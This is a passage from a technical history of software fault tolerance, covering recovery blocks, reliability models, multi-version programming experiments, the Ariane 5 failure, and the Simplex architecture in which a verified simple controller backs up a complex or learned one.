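| Outer | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
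| Deepest | 9 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Total | 13 | | 0.0013 | 0.0000139 |

The tests reduce the probability of an undetected error by a factor of 94, from 0.0013 to about 0.000014. Most of the remaining probability comes from just one of the 13 sections, the outermost, because its errors pass through only one test before reaching the user. Halving *g* to 0.05 would reduce the total to about 0.000006.

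Whether nesting can safely go deeper depends on the product *gM*. Here it is 0.3, so each further level adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed about 0.0000143, however many levels there are. If each alternate contained 20 inner blocks instead of three, *gM* would be 2. The inner blocks would then let through more undetected errors than the next test could remove, and the total would grow with every level.

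Much of the improvement depends on each outer test having an independent chance to catch an error that an inner test missed. If all the tests miss the same errors, the nine deepest sections effectively have one test each instead of three. The total is then 0.00013, only 10 times better than with no tests.

### Why a third alternate adds so little

Melliar-Smith's final formula does not depend on the number of alternates, as long as there are at least two. In the example, the outermost test detects an error in the primary about once in 8,000 runs, and the block then needs its second alternate. It needs a third only if the test also detects an error in the second, which happens about once in 64 million runs if the errors are independent. An undetected error occurs about once in 72,000 runs, so it is nearly 900 times as likely as running out of two alternates. Adding a third would make running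 out less likely but would not reduce the risk of an undetected error.

The second alternate matters a great deal by comparison. With only a primary at every level, the same tests would catch nearly all the errors, but the program would have nothing else to try. Almost the whole 0.0013 would become reported failures instead of undetected ones. That may be an improvement in a payroll office, where somebody can look into the problem later, but it is much less useful in an aircraft.

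The model behind the argument for stopping at two omits false rejections. Suppose the outermost test rejects one correct answer in a thousand, and rejects that answer whichever alternate supplies it, as the sort test does with rounded sums. Adding alternates will not help, and the block fails with a probability of 0.001. That is about 70 times the probability of an undetected error and close to the 0.0013 probability of failure for the program with no tests. A stricter test that lowers *g* may still make the system less reliable if it raises *r*.

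A model by Scott, then at North Carolina State University, includes false rejections and failures to restore the old state. Slivinski and colleagues found that only this type of model in their survey had even partial support from experiment. Scott took 16 acceptable programs from a group of 65 students and combined them into recovery blocks with three alternates, assuming various levels of reliability for the acceptance test. Even at a test reliability of 0.75, the block did better than a single program at the 95 percent confidence level, though not at the 99 percent level. But the model failed to predict the block's reliability when the test was imperfect.

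Scott's result suggests that a mediocre test can be worth having when the programs are ordinary student work, but it does not show whether the same is true for better programs. His model allowed the alternates to fail together but still assumed that the test was independent of them.

### Faults that everything shares

Melliar-Smith considered complete independence unrealistic and recalculated with two extreme types of fault. Random coding errors are independent of one another and of the tests, as before. Systematic design errors affect every alternate and every test alike, so no test detects them. If a section of code produces systematic errors with probability *s*, they contribute *s*(1 + *M* + … + *M*^(*L*−1)), with or without recovery blocks.

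If *s* is 0.00001 in the example, a tenth of the random error rate, the total without recovery blocks is 13 × 0.00011, or 0.00143. With them, the random errors contribute 0.0000139 as before and the shared errors contribute 0.00013, for a total of about 0.000144. The improvement falls from 94-fold to 10-fold, although only one error in eleven is shared.

A better test would hardly help at this point. Even if it caught every random error, the shared errors would still leave 0.00013, and the improvement would be 11-fold. To gain more, the designer has to make the test or the alternates less likely to share the mistake.

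How much a recovery block can help therefore depends on the mix of faults in the program it protects. A new program has many coding faults and some design faults, and Melliar-Smith expected recovery blocks to help such a program substantially. He added that many systems never get beyond this stage. Flight-control programs do, because their developers test them so thoroughly that few random faults remain, and those few tend to show up in service. Design faults are more likely to survive, because the people who check the program may share the misunderstanding that produced them.

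Suppose that validation, the checking before release, makes random errors in the example 100 times rarer but only halves the shared ones. The figure for the program without recovery blocks falls from 0.00143 to 0.000078. Adding recovery blocks then reduces it only to about 0.000065, or by about a sixth, because better validation leaves less for them to catch.

Most real faults lie between the two extremes. Melliar-Smith argued that rigorous validation is likely to include most, if not all, of the checks in the acceptance tests. A fault that the acceptance tests can detect will therefore probably have been found before release, and the faults that remain are mostly ones those tests cannot detect. Recovery blocks could help substantially only if most of the remaining faults were hard for the validators to find but easy for the acceptance tests to detect. He thought this would be hard to argue.

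Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks do not "by themselves" improve reliability enough to meet the stringent requirements of flight control, despite a counterargument in his own analysis. A typical result passes through several tests, and alternates may be available at several levels, so the system may still detect a partly shared fault and recover from it. Developers also cannot try every input before release, whereas an acceptance test runs on the input that actually arrives. This could matter for a fault that only a very rare input activates, provided the test would detect the error. But Melliar-Smith also thought it almost impossible to estimate how often the remaining faults would cause failures, so a designer using recovery blocks could not easily show that the requirement had been met.

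### Keeping the old version

Melliar-Smith did see one promising use for recovery blocks in flight control, which he credits to NASA staff. Developers first build a simple program and an acceptance test and validate both at great expense, for instance by formal proof. The program is safe but may give a rough ride or waste fuel, so the manufacturer and the airlines will want to change it, and every change could introduce faults. The developers therefore install the improved version as the primary and keep the old program as an alternate, under the original test.

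Using the old version as the alternate avoids the hardest part of the argument about independence. The alternate does not have to come from a separate team with different habits of thought, because its reliability rests on its own validation. If the new version inherits a fault from the old one, that fault leaves the aircraft no worse off than before. The old version must be free of the faults that the changes introduced, and it is, because it predates them. Simcox thought this use of recovery blocks potentially very important, since a system could return automatically to a version that people already trusted.

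The acceptance test must provide the reliability instead. Suppose the old program fails once in a billion runs and the new one produces an error once in 100,000. If the test misses a tenth of those errors (*g* = 0.1), undetected errors from the new program would occur once in a million runs, a thousand times the old program's failure rate. To lose no reliability, the test must miss no more than about one error in 10,000. Melliar-Smith's proposal therefore includes an acceptance test as carefully validated as the old program. The test has to define which commands are safe and still leave room for improvement. It cannot simply compare the new program's commands with the old one's, because the new program is supposed to fly the aircraft differently.

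Old versions can also become incompatible with the programs around them. Melliar-Smith points out that when a system restores an earlier state and sends saved messages through a different alternate, the format and purpose of the messages have to suit that alternate. A program from several releases ago may be unable to process a message written for its successor. Conversations avoid this difficulty because they require the processes to interact but let each set of alternates do so in its own way. Without conversations, developers have to keep the old version compatible with every later change to its surroundings and validate any changes they make to it for that purpose.

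## 1981–1996: what experiments and accidents showed

In the early 1980s, the Newcastle group measured how well recovery blocks worked in a realistic program, a naval command and control system. Anderson, Barrett and colleagues published the results in 1985 in *Software fault tolerance*.

### The naval trial

The group added recovery blocks to a realistic version of the system and ran it through a variety of action scenarios in a simulated tactical environment, in three phases of experiment. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the program as about 8,000 lines of CORAL 66, a language for real-time work. It was a medium-sized project for its time, and professional programmers wrote it to "normal commercial" standards. The group identified 222 potential failures, and the recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of them, or about 74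 percent.

That left 57 failures, a reduction by a factor of almost four. The worked example of Melliar-Smith's model gave a factor of 94, but it assumed independent faults and a recovery mechanism that always worked. Anderson and colleagues believed that their prototype routines for saving and restoring state had limited the result. Those routines may have caused anywhere from none to all of the 57 failures, and in the remaining cases either the test passed a wrong result or no alternate produced a good one. The 74 percent therefore cannot be converted into a false acceptance rate *g*. It also counts failures, not faults, so a single fault that recurred in many scenarios could have changed it substantially.

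The recovery blocks made the program larger and slower and increased its memory use. The trial is good evidence that they can help ordinary commercial software, where Melliar-Smith expected them to help. It is much weaker evidence that they can help thoroughly validated flight-control programs.

A command system runs many processes at once, so its designers also have to prevent the domino effect. Simcox describes a way to do this in MASCOT, a British method for building real-time software. The designers decide in advance which processes will recover together and which shared data areas they may use. Each group, called a dialogue, has a common recovery point, which makes it a practical version of a Newcastle conversation. Where a dialogue meets a part of the system that cannot roll back, the designers need forward recovery, and Simcox notes that clearing the message channel is sometimes enough.

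Slivinski and colleagues did their research for NASA between October 1983 and April 1984, before the naval results appeared. They concluded that fault-tolerant software was ready for use outside the laboratory. They had found some evidence that it improved reliability and none that it did harm when properly applied, but they called the experience limited and said the field still lacked the data to check its models. Their two outside reviewers were Anderson, from Newcastle, and John Kelly, from the University of California, Los Angeles, where Avižienis worked on N-version programming. Both came from groups with a stake in the answer, which may account for some of the optimism. Despite the lack of data, the American aviation authority and Atomic Energy of Canada had already begun to require dissimilar software in some of the systems they certified.

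### Running both alternates at once

An ordinary recovery block is slowest when something has gone wrong, because it starts the second alternate only after the first has failed. Kim and Welch addressed this delay in the 1980s with the distributed recovery block, which spreads the block over two computers.

1. Both computers receive the same input. The first runs the primary while the second runs the other alternate.
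2. Each computer applies the acceptance test to its own result.
3. If the first computer's result passes, that computer delivers it and notifies the second.
4. If the result fails, or the first computer stays silent past a time limit, the second delivers its own result, provided that it passed. The computers then exchange roles.

Suppose the primary takes 40 milliseconds, the alternate 30 and the acceptance test 5, and the answer is due within 60. If the primary's result fails the test, an ordinary recovery block needs 80 milliseconds, plus the time to restore the old state, and misses the deadline. With two computers, the second runs the alternate while the first runs the primary, so it has a tested result after 35 milliseconds. When the primary's result fails the test at 45 milliseconds, the second computer can deliver its own result at once.

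The arrangement also handles a computer breaking down, since the second one takes over in either case. Smith and Maguire thought the idea was viable but of limited use to programmers. Kim and Welch had built their blocks by hand for one application, with two alternates each, on processors that shared a memory, so their trial could not show what would happen if the link between two separate machines failed. A second computer also doesn't improve the test. Both machines apply the same one, so *g* is unchanged, and a fault common to both alternates now makes them fail at the same time instead of one after the other.

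### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A second alternate is useful only if it works on inputs that make the primary fail. Early experiments with several versions of a program had not really tested this. In two of them, the researchers took agreement between two versions as proof that both were right, which would have hidden any mistake the two had in common. Taylor had also reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe.

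Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and answered their questions by email so that nobody picked up a hint in conversation.

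Knight and Leveson considered a program finished once it had passed 200 random trials. They call this an acceptance test, but it took place before release, whereas the acceptance test in a recovery block runs while the program is in use. They used a different set of 200 trials for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th version, which had already been tested in several million trials in an earlier project.

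Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the number observed. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

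The published counts show more exactly what this result means for recovery blocks, although people often take it as bad news for every method that depends on design diversity. The table averages over all 351 pairs of programs.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program alone | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair, as observed | 13 |
| Both programs in a pair, if independent | 0.4 |

A recovery block with two of these programs, picked at random, and a perfect acceptance test would fail 13 times in a million, 54 times less often than one program alone. The second program would recover from about 98 percent of the primary's failures. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 1,900 times, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly underestimated the failure rate.

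Some pairs did much worse than the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. With version 8 as the primary and version 20 as the backup, the backup would have failed every time it was needed, even with a perfect acceptance test. With the order reversed and the same test, version 8 would have given correct results on 613 of the 936 inputs that version 20 failed on. A designer cannot know beforehand which kind of pair they have.

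Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, but the cosines of 0 and 0.1 degrees differ by less than two parts in a million, so a limited-precision comparison can treat different angles as equal. Other programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was 0 degrees, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Neither mistake came from the specification.

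One objection is that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson replied that many had worked professionally, and that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them had several faults in common with others. Avižienis and his former students objected instead to the development process. They argued that a better process would have kept the versions independent, and that their own experiments had not shown the same effect. Ashmore and colleagues similarly note that nobody in these studies worked under the rigorous process used for aircraft software. This does limit how far the studies' numbers apply to aircraft software, but it is a weak reason to expect independence, because a rigorous process removes the easy faults first, and the ones that remain may be those that everybody finds hard.

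The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, which is a reason not to apply the result to a whole air traffic system, but recovery blocks are usually small too. Ashmore and colleagues cite 1993 work by Tomek and others, who thought diversity was hard to achieve in recovery blocks partly because the alternates are small and partly because they all receive the same input. Knight and Leveson said only that independence had failed for this one problem, and that their result did not mean N-version programming never works. Their experiment had no run-time acceptance test, so it provides no evidence about *g*.

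### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that assumes only that some inputs are harder than others. The programmers need not copy from one another, or even think alike in general.

Take all the programs that competent programmers might write for a given specification, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them that fail on the input *x*. A program picked at random fails on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*). Two programs picked separately both fail on it with probability *θ*(*x*)², so on any one input their failures are independent. To get the overall rates, average over the inputs that arrive in service. One program fails with probability E[*θ*], the mean of *θ*, and two fail together with probability E[*θ*²]. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

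P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the answer under independence. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | One program fails | Two programs both fail |
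|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Easy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 2.5% |

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. The true probability is 2.5 percent, ten times as high, and the difference of 2.25 percentage points equals the variance.

In a recovery block, the second alternate runs only after the primary has failed, which in this example happens only on hard inputs. A program that fails on 5 percent of all inputs therefore fails on half of those it receives as the second alternate. Adding a third alternate cuts the joint failure rate from 2.5 percent to 1.25 percent, but would have cut it twentyfold if failures were independent. The acceptance test can have the same problem. If it gives the wrong verdict on 5 percent of all inputs, but its mistakes fall on the same hard inputs and it is wrong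 on half of them, it passes half of the primary's wrong results, and *g* is 0.5.

The model assumes that all the programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller later let the two programs come from different pools, written by different methods. The chance that both programs fail together then depends on whether the two methods tend to produce errors on the same inputs. If one method goes wrong only on one tenth of the inputs and the other only on a different tenth, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. Smith and Maguire read this work as giving little hope for several versions written by one method and some promise for versions written by different methods. A 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla, described by Ashmore and colleagues, gives this some support. It covered more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website and found that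 programs in different languages were more diverse. For instance, programmers were more likely to get a certain kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal. But the benefit of a second version shrank as the individual versions became more reliable.

### The same program on a different input

Writing a second program is expensive, and the Virginia experiment had shown that it may fail on the same inputs as the first. In 1988, Paul Ammann, who had written one of the 27 programs and run much of the testing, and Knight published a cheaper approach that keeps a single program and changes its input.

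Ammann and Knight's retry block, like a recovery block, runs a program and checks the result with an acceptance test. If the result fails, the system re-expresses the input, writing the same problem in a different form, and runs the same program again. It repeats this until a result passes or time runs out. Ammann and Knight called the general approach data diversity, by analogy with design diversity. It relies on the observation that faults left in a well-tested program tend to show up only in small regions of the input space, so a small change to the input may be enough to move it out of such a region.

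The straight-line fault shows how this can work. Suppose a faulty program receives the points (1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and measures the angle at the first point. The other two points lie on opposite sides of it, so the angle is 180 degrees. The program wrongly answers that the points are not on a line. If the system gives it the same points with (0, 0) first, the angle is 0 and the program answers correctly. This is a legitimate re-expression because the order of the points doesn't affect the true answer. Rotating all three points about the origin would also be legitimate, but it wouldn't help, because the angle would still be 180 degrees.

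Someone has to choose a change that preserves the meaning of the input but avoids the fault, without knowing what the fault is. Ashmore and colleagues consider this the practical difficulty. Adding noise to a sensor reading is easy, but too little may leave the input in the region that triggers the fault, and too much changes the input's meaning. Some systems receive different inputs without anyone having to alter them. Two sensors at different places on an aircraft never give quite the same reading, though their readings will not differ by much if both are working properly. For data that changes slowly, Simcox suggests giving different versions of the program readings from neighbouring moments.

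A retry block needs an acceptance test as good as a recovery block's. In the example, the system tries the second order only if the test detects that the first answer was wrong. A retry also cannot help if the programmer misunderstood the task, because the program then gives the wrong answer however the system expresses the input.

### Asking programmers to write the checks

In all of these schemes, the quality of the test depends on the person who writes it. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The use of self checks and voting in software error detection*, measured how well programmers write such checks. They asked 24 programmers, working separately, to write checks for an aerospace program. Each programmer first wrote checks from the requirements alone, then added checks to an existing program written for the same requirements. Leveson and colleagues ran the modified programs to see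 which errors the checks detected, and compared the results with simple voting among several versions.

The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks that might have worked missed an error because the programmer had put them in the wrong place. Checks also raised many false alarms, reporting errors that did not exist. In a recovery block, these would be false rejections. In general, checks based on the requirements alone did less well than those checks combined with others based on the code.

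But the checks also revealed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed in tests on a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the checks' access to the program's working variables during execution, since voting compares only final results.

The Newcastle acceptance test has no access to the alternates' internals, so its author writes it mostly from the requirements, which was the weaker method in the study. The extra check that Shrivastava and Akinpelu proposed putting inside the primary is closer to the stronger method. However, a programmer who reads the code before writing a check may also adopt any misunderstanding behind the code. Making a check independent therefore conflicts to some extent with making it well informed, and the study does not settle how to balance the two.

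The damage from a shared misunderstanding depends on which parts share it. In *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat and colleagues (1990) modelled a recovery block with two alternates. A fault that only the alternates share leads to what they call a benign failure, because the block reports it and the surrounding system can still react. A fault that the primary shares with the acceptance test leads to a catastrophic failure, because there is no warning.

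They also worked out when a recovery block is better than its primary running alone. Let *q*P be the probability that a fault in the primary alone causes an error, *q*T the same for the test, and *q*S the probability that the second alternate fails from a fault of its own once the system has called on it. In their simpler model, the block fails less often than the primary if

*q*T < *q*P (1 − *q*S) / (1 − *q*P *q*S)

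Shared faults do not affect this condition, because they would have made the primary fail anyway. If the second alternate rarely fails, the test must go wrong roughly less often than the primary. If the second alternate fails half the time it is needed, as in the example with hard inputs, the test must go wrong less than about half as often as the primary. Arlat and colleagues expected real blocks to meet the condition, since a test is usually simpler than the program it checks. The results from the 24 programmers are a reason to check this in each case.

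### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, in June 1996, even though it carried a backup computer. As Ashmore and colleagues recount, the rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its position and motion. They ran in parallel, with identical hardware and software. One calculation produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. The active unit detected the overflow and shut itself down, as its designers had intended. The backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason, so it could not take over.

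Designers were still relying on identical copies two decades after Randell argued against them, and some continued to. Ashmore and colleagues describe a later failure at NATS, the British air traffic control company, in which a primary server hit a fault and shut down, and the standby, running the same software, hit the same fault and shut down too. The failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

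Ariane 5 had no second design to try, so its failure is evidence against identical backups, not against recovery blocks. It also bears on the proposal to keep a trusted old version as the alternate. The inquiry into the accident found that the software had come from Ariane 4, where it had worked, and that the new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced the number that did not fit. A program's good service record is evidence only about the conditions in which it ran. Ashmore and colleagues also warn that an old version is the wrong backup if the new one was written to fix a safety problem.

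The inquiry also found that the calculation that overflowed served no purpose after liftoff. The check correctly detected an error, but the shutdown that followed did far more harm than the error would have done. A recovery block around that one calculation, with a last alternate that kept the previous value, could have let the unit continue supplying the measurements the rocket needed. But the designers would have had to put a block there, and they had left the conversion unprotected because they believed the number could never grow large enough to overflow.

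## From the 1990s: a simple controller as backup for a complex or learned one

A recovery block could have restored the variables in Ariane 5's software, but not the rocket's position a second earlier. Any program that steers a vehicle has this problem, because the vehicle has already moved by the time a test finds that a steering command was bad. The test therefore has to run before the command takes effect, and it has to check whether a backup could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards.

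In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built the Simplex architecture on this principle. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller that engineers have verified is the backup. A switching rule takes the place of the acceptance test and determines at every step which controller runs the machine.

### Safe instead of correct

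To show how this differs from a recovery block, Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, first describes a recovery block with an unverified fast sort as the primary and a formally verified bubble sort as the alternate. The fast sort can reach the list only through a small verified program that lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. A faulty sort therefore cannot turn 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2, the wrong result that passed Melliar-Smith's test. The acceptance test only has to check the order, which takes one pass through the list. If the order is wrong or time runs out, the bubble sort takes over, so the final output is correct whatever the fast sort does.

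This works because a sorted list is easy to recognise. A command to turn the wheel two degrees to the left is harder to check, because many commands may be reasonable at any moment and nobody can say which one is correct. Sha's system therefore rejects only commands that might lead to instability and carries out the rest, without deciding whether they are correct. He applies the same reasoning to a morphine pump that a hospital patient controls after surgery, which has to be safe even though nobody can verify that the patient will use it correctly.

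An earlier paper by Sha (2001) calls the approach forward recovery. Forward recovery usually depends on knowing what went wrong, but the simple controller needs only the vehicle's position and motion. Sha also questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, summarizes its conclusion that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions. Given the results of Knight and Leveson's experiment, such a core is an easier goal than two complex programs that fail on different inputs.

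Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. This is much like keeping an old, validated version as the alternate in a recovery block. The laws had been in service for more than 25 years, but as Ariane 5 showed, such a record is evidence of reliability only to the extent that the new vehicle flies like the old one.

### An architecture for upgrades

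Simplex began as a way to change software in factories and weapons without stopping them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better production process from its own research department. The line manager would not risk another change to the control code because the last one had stopped the process.

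Voting doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, so the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third. Sha and colleagues wanted to allow controllers that give different outputs, as long as they all meet the same requirements. Their everyday example is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which is much worse than a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

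A machine's states can be divided into three classes: operational states, in which it works normally; mishap states, in which it causes damage or injury; and hazardous states, which lie between the two. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. A switching rule has to act while some of that margin remains.

To demonstrate the idea, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it was running and add any bug they liked. According to the report, these changes could improve the control but never make it worse. The report does not give the number of bugs, and faults that visitors invent on the spot are no more representative than the deliberate damage in Anderson and Kerr's trial. The design can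 also handle an endless loop in the new code, which a safety test alone would not, by giving the safety controller a higher priority on the processor so that it still runs.

### The recoverable set

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define exactly which states the simple controller can recover from. Let *s* be the present state of the machine and *f*(*s*, *a*) its state one step after it carries out the command *a*. Let *β*(*s*) be the command that the simple controller would give, and *U* the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states that includes nothing from *U* and that the simple controller never leaves:

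if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R*

The switching rule accepts the complex controller's command *a* only if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. Otherwise it uses the simple controller's command. A machine that starts in *R* is therefore still in *R* after every step, whichever controller supplied the command, and never reaches *U*. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, which may be buggy or badly trained. A false acceptance can still occur if the model *f* is wrong, *s* is misread, *R* is worked out incorrectly, or the decision arrives too late.

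Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. A learned controller is driving, and the simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The system makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and between decisions the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

1. In 0.1 seconds the car travels at most 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m, and its speed rises to 20.2 m/s.
2. Braking to a stop from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 m.
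3. The car therefore needs 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 m.

The system accepts the learned controller's command only while the gap exceeds about 42.8 m. If it accepts a command at 42.9 m and the car then accelerates as hard as it can, the gap at the next decision is 40.89 m. The system rejects the next command, and the brakes stop the car 9 cm from the obstacle.

Testing only whether the car could stop from its present state would not be enough. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop, so that test would accept the command with a gap of 41 m. A tenth of a second later the car could need 40.8 m and have only 39 m, and it would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

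The 9 cm also depends on the road. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 51 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 9 m/s, even though the system applied its rule correctly. A worn brake would have a similar effect. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) deals with physical failures of this kind by adding a monitor that measures how uncertain the machine's behaviour has become. The system can switch controllers based on that measure as well as on the machine's state. The backup controller also has to tolerate a range of such failures, which makes it more complex.

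### What a cautious test wastes

A false rejection in Simplex switches control to the worse controller but doesn't cause a crash. The 42.8 m limit assumes the hardest possible acceleration, whatever the learned controller proposed. Phan and colleagues list this worst-case assumption as one way to build the test. Another is to simulate the proposed command for one step. If the learned controller proposes to brake gently, at 2 m/s², the simulation gives a limit of 41.2 m.

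Knowing what the obstacle is makes a far larger difference. If it is another car travelling at 20 m/s that cannot brake harder than 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, and the limit falls to about 2.8 m. A test that treats every object as stationary would not let the learned controller follow another car at a distance of 30 m.

For a car that only brakes, one line of arithmetic gives the recoverable set. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, and the system rejects every command that leads outside it. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* enlarges this set by calculating, while the machine runs, which states it could reach. On an inverted pendulum, it reports a verified region more than twice as large as an earlier method gave. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) also starts with a set proved in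 advance and extends it during operation, and its test cases include driving on a race track. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the simple controller beforehand, so all the assurance comes from the run-time check.

A robot may not have time to complete a proof before its next command is due. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore do the heavy calculation in advance for many ranges of conditions, and the robot then assembles the safe region that fits its current situation. They also give the robot several simple controllers to choose from, since one may be able to recover where another cannot.

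The researchers tested this on a wheeled robot that had to follow a path. The primary was a learned controller trained to imitate examples of driving. The robot stayed safe, even when they injected faults. Each switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, and it matters more because a single late decision can make the robot brake too late.

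### Retraining the controller that failed

In the original Simplex, a complex controller that had produced an unsafe command stayed off until somebody switched it back on. Phan and colleagues use a neural network as the complex controller and retrain it while the simple one is in charge. At each step the network proposes a command, which the system simulates but does not carry out. If the command would have taken the system out of the recoverable set, the network receives a large penalty.

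Phan and colleagues' main test was a simulated rover that drove to a target through 12 fixed obstacles. The simple controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Those 456 runs provided about 71,000 retraining steps. They then ran the network by itself from 1,000 random starting points, before and after the retraining.

| Result of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
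| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed a command that the test would reject | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The improvement is large, but the eight remaining runs show that the rover still needs the simple controller. A second simulation controlled insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once it has been given, so the simple controller can only turn off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and the simple controller had to step in during 250 of the first 400 runs but none of the remaining 9,600.

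The penalty proved essential. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unsafe command with the simple controller's safe one and having the networks learn only from the safe command. When they tested these networks alone, all 1,000 runs ended in an unsafe command, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for their unsafe commands completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. A network that learns behind a safety mechanism may therefore come to depend on it.

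Retraining also makes the learned controller less independent of the test, because it penalises only what the test detects. The rover has 32 distance sensors, and its test assumes that no obstacle sticks out more than 1 cm into the blind space between two of them. A thin pole could break that assumption, and the test would then accept a command to drive into it. Retraining would not discourage that command. As with Melliar-Smith's thoroughly validated programs, a growing share of the remaining faults would be ones that the test cannot detect.

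### The dangers of switching

If control can pass back to the learned controller, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. The rover avoids this by using two limits. At top speed, the simple controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, but the learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

Rapid switching can wear out the motors and can also make the machine unstable, even if each controller is stable alone, because each may undo the other's progress. Jäger and colleagues describe two remedies. Designers can prove that every switch leaves the machine closer to a stable state by some fixed measure, or they can make each controller stay in charge for a minimum time. A minimum time is safe only for passing control between simple controllers or back to the complex one, because an emergency takeover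 cannot wait.

Two alternatives avoid the abrupt handover. A safety filter changes the complex controller's command as little as possible to make it safe, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the filter may turn on and off repeatedly near the limit, and that its calculation may not finish in time. A blending design mixes the two controllers' commands, giving the simple one more weight as danger approaches. The mixed command can be worse than either original, as when one controller steers left around a tree, the other steers right, and the average steers into the tree.

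A newly started controller can also jerk the machine if it has no information about what has happened so far. In the 1995 design, a new controller receives the inputs for a while and calculates commands that aren't used. It takes over only when those commands have settled.

### When the sensors are wrong

All of these tests depend on knowing the machine's state. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that traditional safety monitors often rely on the assumption that this state is known. If a camera system misses a pedestrian, the braking rule works with an infinite gap and accepts everything. A simple laser rangefinder is more trustworthy, but it cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and Ferreira and colleagues consider stopping for every object it detects too conservative.

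*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Perception Simplex, which pairs a car's learned perception with a conventional obstacle detector. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Because the detector involves no learning, its designers can prove which obstacles it will detect. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings.

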